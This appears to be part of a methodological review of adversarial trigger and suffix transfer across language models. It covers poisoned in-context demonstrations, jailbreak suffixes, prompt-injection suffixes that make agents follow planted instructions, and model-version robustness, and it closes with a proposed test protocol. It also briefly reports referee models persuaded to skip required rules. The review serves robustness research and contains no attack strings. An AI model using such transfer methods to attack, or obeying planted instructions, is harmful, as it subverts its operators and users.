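| Study | Input | Task | Template | Position | Demonstrations | Model size | Model family | Training method | Model version |
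|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues | Yes | | | | | Yes | Yes | | |
| Xu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | | | Yes | Yes | |
| Zhou and colleagues | Yes | | | | Yes | | | | |
| *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning* | Yes | | Yes | | Yes | Partly | Yes | | |
| Raina and colleagues | Yes | | | | | | Yes | | |
| Meade and colleagues | Yes | | | | | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
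| Rajeev and colleagues | Yes | | | | | | Yes | Yes | |
| Soor and colleagues | Yes | | | | Partly | | Yes | | |
| Wu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | | | | | | | |
| Liu and colleagues (*FlipJev*) | Yes | Yes | Partly | | | | | | |
| Liu and colleagues (*Robustness Over Time*) | | | | | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Ten of the eleven studies tried new inputs and eight tried other model families, but only one compared model versions. None fully tested moving the trigger tokens to a new position. Wu and colleagues ran a new search for each position, and Zhou and colleagues say they did not examine the tokens' position within a demonstration. Research on refusals has gone further. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) describes testing tokens optimised as a prefix or a suffix in both positions, and on other models.

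### The emptiest cells

Only one study in the table tested triggers in demonstrations on models other than the one used to find them. In *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning*, a search on Llama-2-7B chose up to five tokens to add to each demonstration. These tokens lowered Llama-2-7B's accuracy on SST-2 from 88.6% to 20.4%. With the same demonstrations, GPT-3.5 lost an average of 14 points across five tasks and GPT-4 lost 11.

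The study has no random-token control, so it is unclear how much of this loss came from the search. Llama's 20% accuracy on a two-way task is also far below chance, so many of its answers may not have been valid labels. No 2026 study appears to have repeated the test on newer models.

The same experiment is one of the few to change the template after the search. The researchers searched for suffixes using one layout and tested them in two others. Accuracy with the suffixes was 20.4% in the original layout and 21.7% and 19.3% in the new ones, so changing the layout made almost no difference. But the layouts differed only in the symbols and labels around each example.

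Changing the form of the answer may matter more. Liu and colleagues asked Jev to judge a statement true or false, or to choose between named options, and found that each type of answer had its own effective triggers. This suggests another possible explanation for the transfer they found between tasks. Their nine questions were about different subjects, but the attack always tried to turn a correct "yes" into "no", so a suffix that pushes Jev towards "no" in general could work on all nine without exploiting anything about the tasks.

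The closest evidence on whether triggers transfer between a prompted model and its fine-tuned copy again comes from studies of refusals. *Snare* (2026) reports that suffixes found on a base model worked much less well on a copy adapted with LoRA. That result comes from work on a defence, so ordinary task training might have a different effect. *One Leak Away* (2025) reports that a pre-trained model's internal vectors help predict which attacks will still work after fine-tuning, which implies that some do. For harmless tasks, no one appears to have published a test of the same trigger on both a frozen model and its fine-tuned copy.

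Most tests on leading commercial models also have other goals. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes suffixes found on Qwen3-4B that were meant to make AI agents follow planted instructions. They succeeded 48% to 61% of the time on Qwen3-4B, 22% to 36% on larger Qwen models, and less than 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs* (2025) did use harmless mathematics questions, and it transferred suffixes from Llama and Qwen models to targets such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, but those suffixes were meant to make the models reason for longer, not to cause errors.

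### How much can a small test miss?

If a trigger works on a share $p$ of inputs, the chance of seeing no success on $n$ independent inputs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result (a one-sided 95% bound):

$$p_{max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Attempts, all unsuccessful | Highest compatible success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 25 | 11.3% |
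| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Meade and colleagues tested transfer between models on 25 requests. A trigger that failed on all 25 could still work on up to 11.3% of similar requests. If the 25 requests resemble each other, they provide less information than independent ones would, and the bound is higher.

The formula also applies to the number of triggers, and Meade and colleagues had three per source. If none of the three transfers, up to 63% of the triggers from that search method might still transfer. Testing each trigger on 1,000 inputs instead of 25 would not lower this bound, because it would only measure the same three triggers more precisely. To bring the bound below 10%, a study needs at least 29 triggers, none of which transfers.

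An average over three triggers can also hide how much they differ. The larger Llama 2 model's own triggers raised its success rate by an average of 4 points, or three extra successes in 75 attempts. Two of the three triggers never worked on the requests used in the search, so the whole increase must come from the third, which raised the rate by about 12 points.

Comparing two models' failure rates takes far more data than setting a limit on one model's rate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a tester needs about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. With 520 prompts, the size of one widely used test set, the chance is 23%.

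Small tests can be enough when the effect is large, as *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) points out, and they are tempting because searches take so much compute. In *FlipJev*, the suffixes changed 114 of 264 correct answers (43%) on new documents from the datasets used to find them, while a neutral note of the kind used as a control changed none. But the results for single datasets rest on about 30 documents each. Three changed answers out of 30 give a rate of 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 27%.

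### Reporting choices that shift the result

Reporting only the best trigger makes transfer look more common than it is. If 20% of triggers transfer, the best of three will transfer 49% of the time, and the best of nine 87% of the time. The abstract of *FlipJev* highlights a suffix that changed 90% to 100% of the answers on five other datasets, but the average across all 72 moves from one dataset to another was 18%. Liu and colleagues report both numbers, which is useful because the first describes an attacker who can try several suffixes and keep the best, and the second describes a typical suffix.

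*AnchorRep* (2026) describes a test on Mistral-7B in which suffixes from apparently failed searches worked better on new requests than suffixes from successful ones. A study that keeps only the triggers with the best search results could therefore discard the ones that transfer best.

Testing a trigger on the same inputs used to search for it usually makes it look more effective. Meade and colleagues did this in their tests between models and still found little transfer, which makes their finding more convincing. The bias was probably small, though, because when they also tried triggers on 25 new requests on four models, the triggers did better on these than on the original ones.

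Transfer tests that leave out a random-token control exaggerate transfer when any odd text easily disturbs the target model. A neutral sentence is a weaker control because it looks more normal. Liu and colleagues added a stricter check by altering the suffixes themselves, for example by changing their words or word order. None of the altered versions changed more than 4% of the answers, so the original wording mattered.

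The agent study counts transfer only for attacks that had already worked on Qwen3-4B. This makes sense for studying what carries over between models, but it overstates an attacker's overall chance of success. If 60% of searches succeed and 40% of the resulting triggers transfer, only 24% of searches produce a trigger that works on the target.

With closed models, hidden filters and fixes often bias tests towards finding no transfer. A failed trigger then shows that it didn't work on the service, but not that it wouldn't work on the model itself.

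### New versions of the same model

Developers often replace their models, and a trigger may still work after the version it was found on has been replaced. *Robustness Over Time* shows that newer versions of a model are not always more robust. In a film-review test without demonstrations, accuracy with altered instructions was 55.6% for the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, 3.8% for the November version and 43.0% for the January 2024 version.

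The altered instructions did not cause most of that dip. With normal instructions, the three versions scored 87.4%, 18.9% and 74.2%. A score of 18.9% on a two-way task suggests that the model often gave no valid answer, and the researchers found that the November version frequently ignored the required format. That version was also the best of the three at refusing harmful requests.

The results for GPT-4 on MNLI, with demonstrations, make the difference between accuracy and robustness even clearer.

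| GPT-4 version | Normal instructions | Altered instructions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 87.1% | 87.7% | +0.6 |
| November 2023 | 83.7% | 82.7% | −1.0 |
| January 2024 | 85.9% | 85.0% | −0.9 |
| April 2024 | 68.5% | 65.2% | −3.3 |

Accuracy with the altered instructions fell by more than 22 points between the first version and the last, but accuracy with normal instructions also fell by almost 19 points. A study that compares versions therefore has to measure clean accuracy again for each one.

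These models are now old, but more recent studies also find uneven progress. The closest in design, *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), concerns refusals. It took inputs found on each of four generations of Gemma and tried them on the others. Because the models also grew from 7 to 31 billion parameters, the study can't separate the effect of a new version from that of a larger model.

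*Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (2026) used a harmless task to test whether persuasive wording could make 22 models, acting as referees in a role-playing game, skip a required dice roll. The wording worked 9.3% of the time on average. GPT-5.5 (7.2%) and Claude Sonnet 5 (3.1%) skipped the roll less often than their predecessors, but some earlier releases in the same families had skipped it more often than the models before them.

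Other evidence suggests steadier progress. *ProbeLLM* (2026), which automatically searches for questions that models get wrong, reports that error rates fell from 81% to 57% across Mistral models and improved significantly across OpenAI models. This kind of search tests ability as much as robustness, which may be why the trend looks smoother.

A small change in average accuracy can also hide many changes in individual answers. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked two versions of Llama 3 the same 2,000 questions ten times each. The newer version scored 1.6 points higher overall. Among questions that were neither always right nor always wrong, it did reliably better on 34% and reliably worse on 28%. Asking each question once would have missed 42% of the reliable changes. So when a new version gets a question wrong with a trigger, the tester has to check that it gets the question right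 without the trigger.

### A protocol for a transfer test

The following design would fill several of the empty cells for a harmless classification task. The numbers are suggestions based on the calculations above.

1. **Searches.** Run 30 independent searches on one open model, with the same budget and different random starts. If none of the 30 triggers transfers, the true share is probably below 9.5%. If 15 do, the 95% confidence interval runs from 31% to 69%.
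2. **Inputs.** Use separate inputs for searching, for choosing settings and for the final test. The final test needs at least 300 inputs, with equal numbers for each label.
3. **Controls.** Test every trigger against random tokens of the same length in the same position, and against its own tokens in shuffled order. Run the prompt without any trigger twice to measure how often answers change by themselves.
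4. **Target models.** Include the source model, another size from its family, its next version, a copy fine-tuned on the task, two open models from other families and two current commercial models. Record the exact version and date for the commercial ones, and repeat the untriggered test at the end in case the provider has changed something.
5. **Other changes.** On the source model, change one thing at a time: the position, the template, the form of the answer, the number of demonstrations and the task. Run a separate set of searches for triggers placed in the demonstrations, and move those to the other models too.
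6. **Definition of success.** Decide in advance what counts as transfer, such as an accuracy loss at least 10 points greater than the loss from random tokens.
7. **Results to report.** Publish the result for each of the 30 triggers, including those that failed on the source model, along with the average and the share that transferred. Give clean accuracy, accuracy for each label and the number of unreadable answers for every target.

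Testing all 30 triggers with both controls on 300 inputs takes 27,000 answers per target, plus 600 without a trigger. That is practical for short classification tasks, and the searches are likely to take longer. Meade and colleagues limited each search to 24 hours, so 30 searches would take up to a month on one machine. A search that only queries a fast model can be much cheaper. One of Liu and colleagues' universal searches, which tests 5,000 candidates on ten documents each, would cost about $2.50 at the price they report for short emails.
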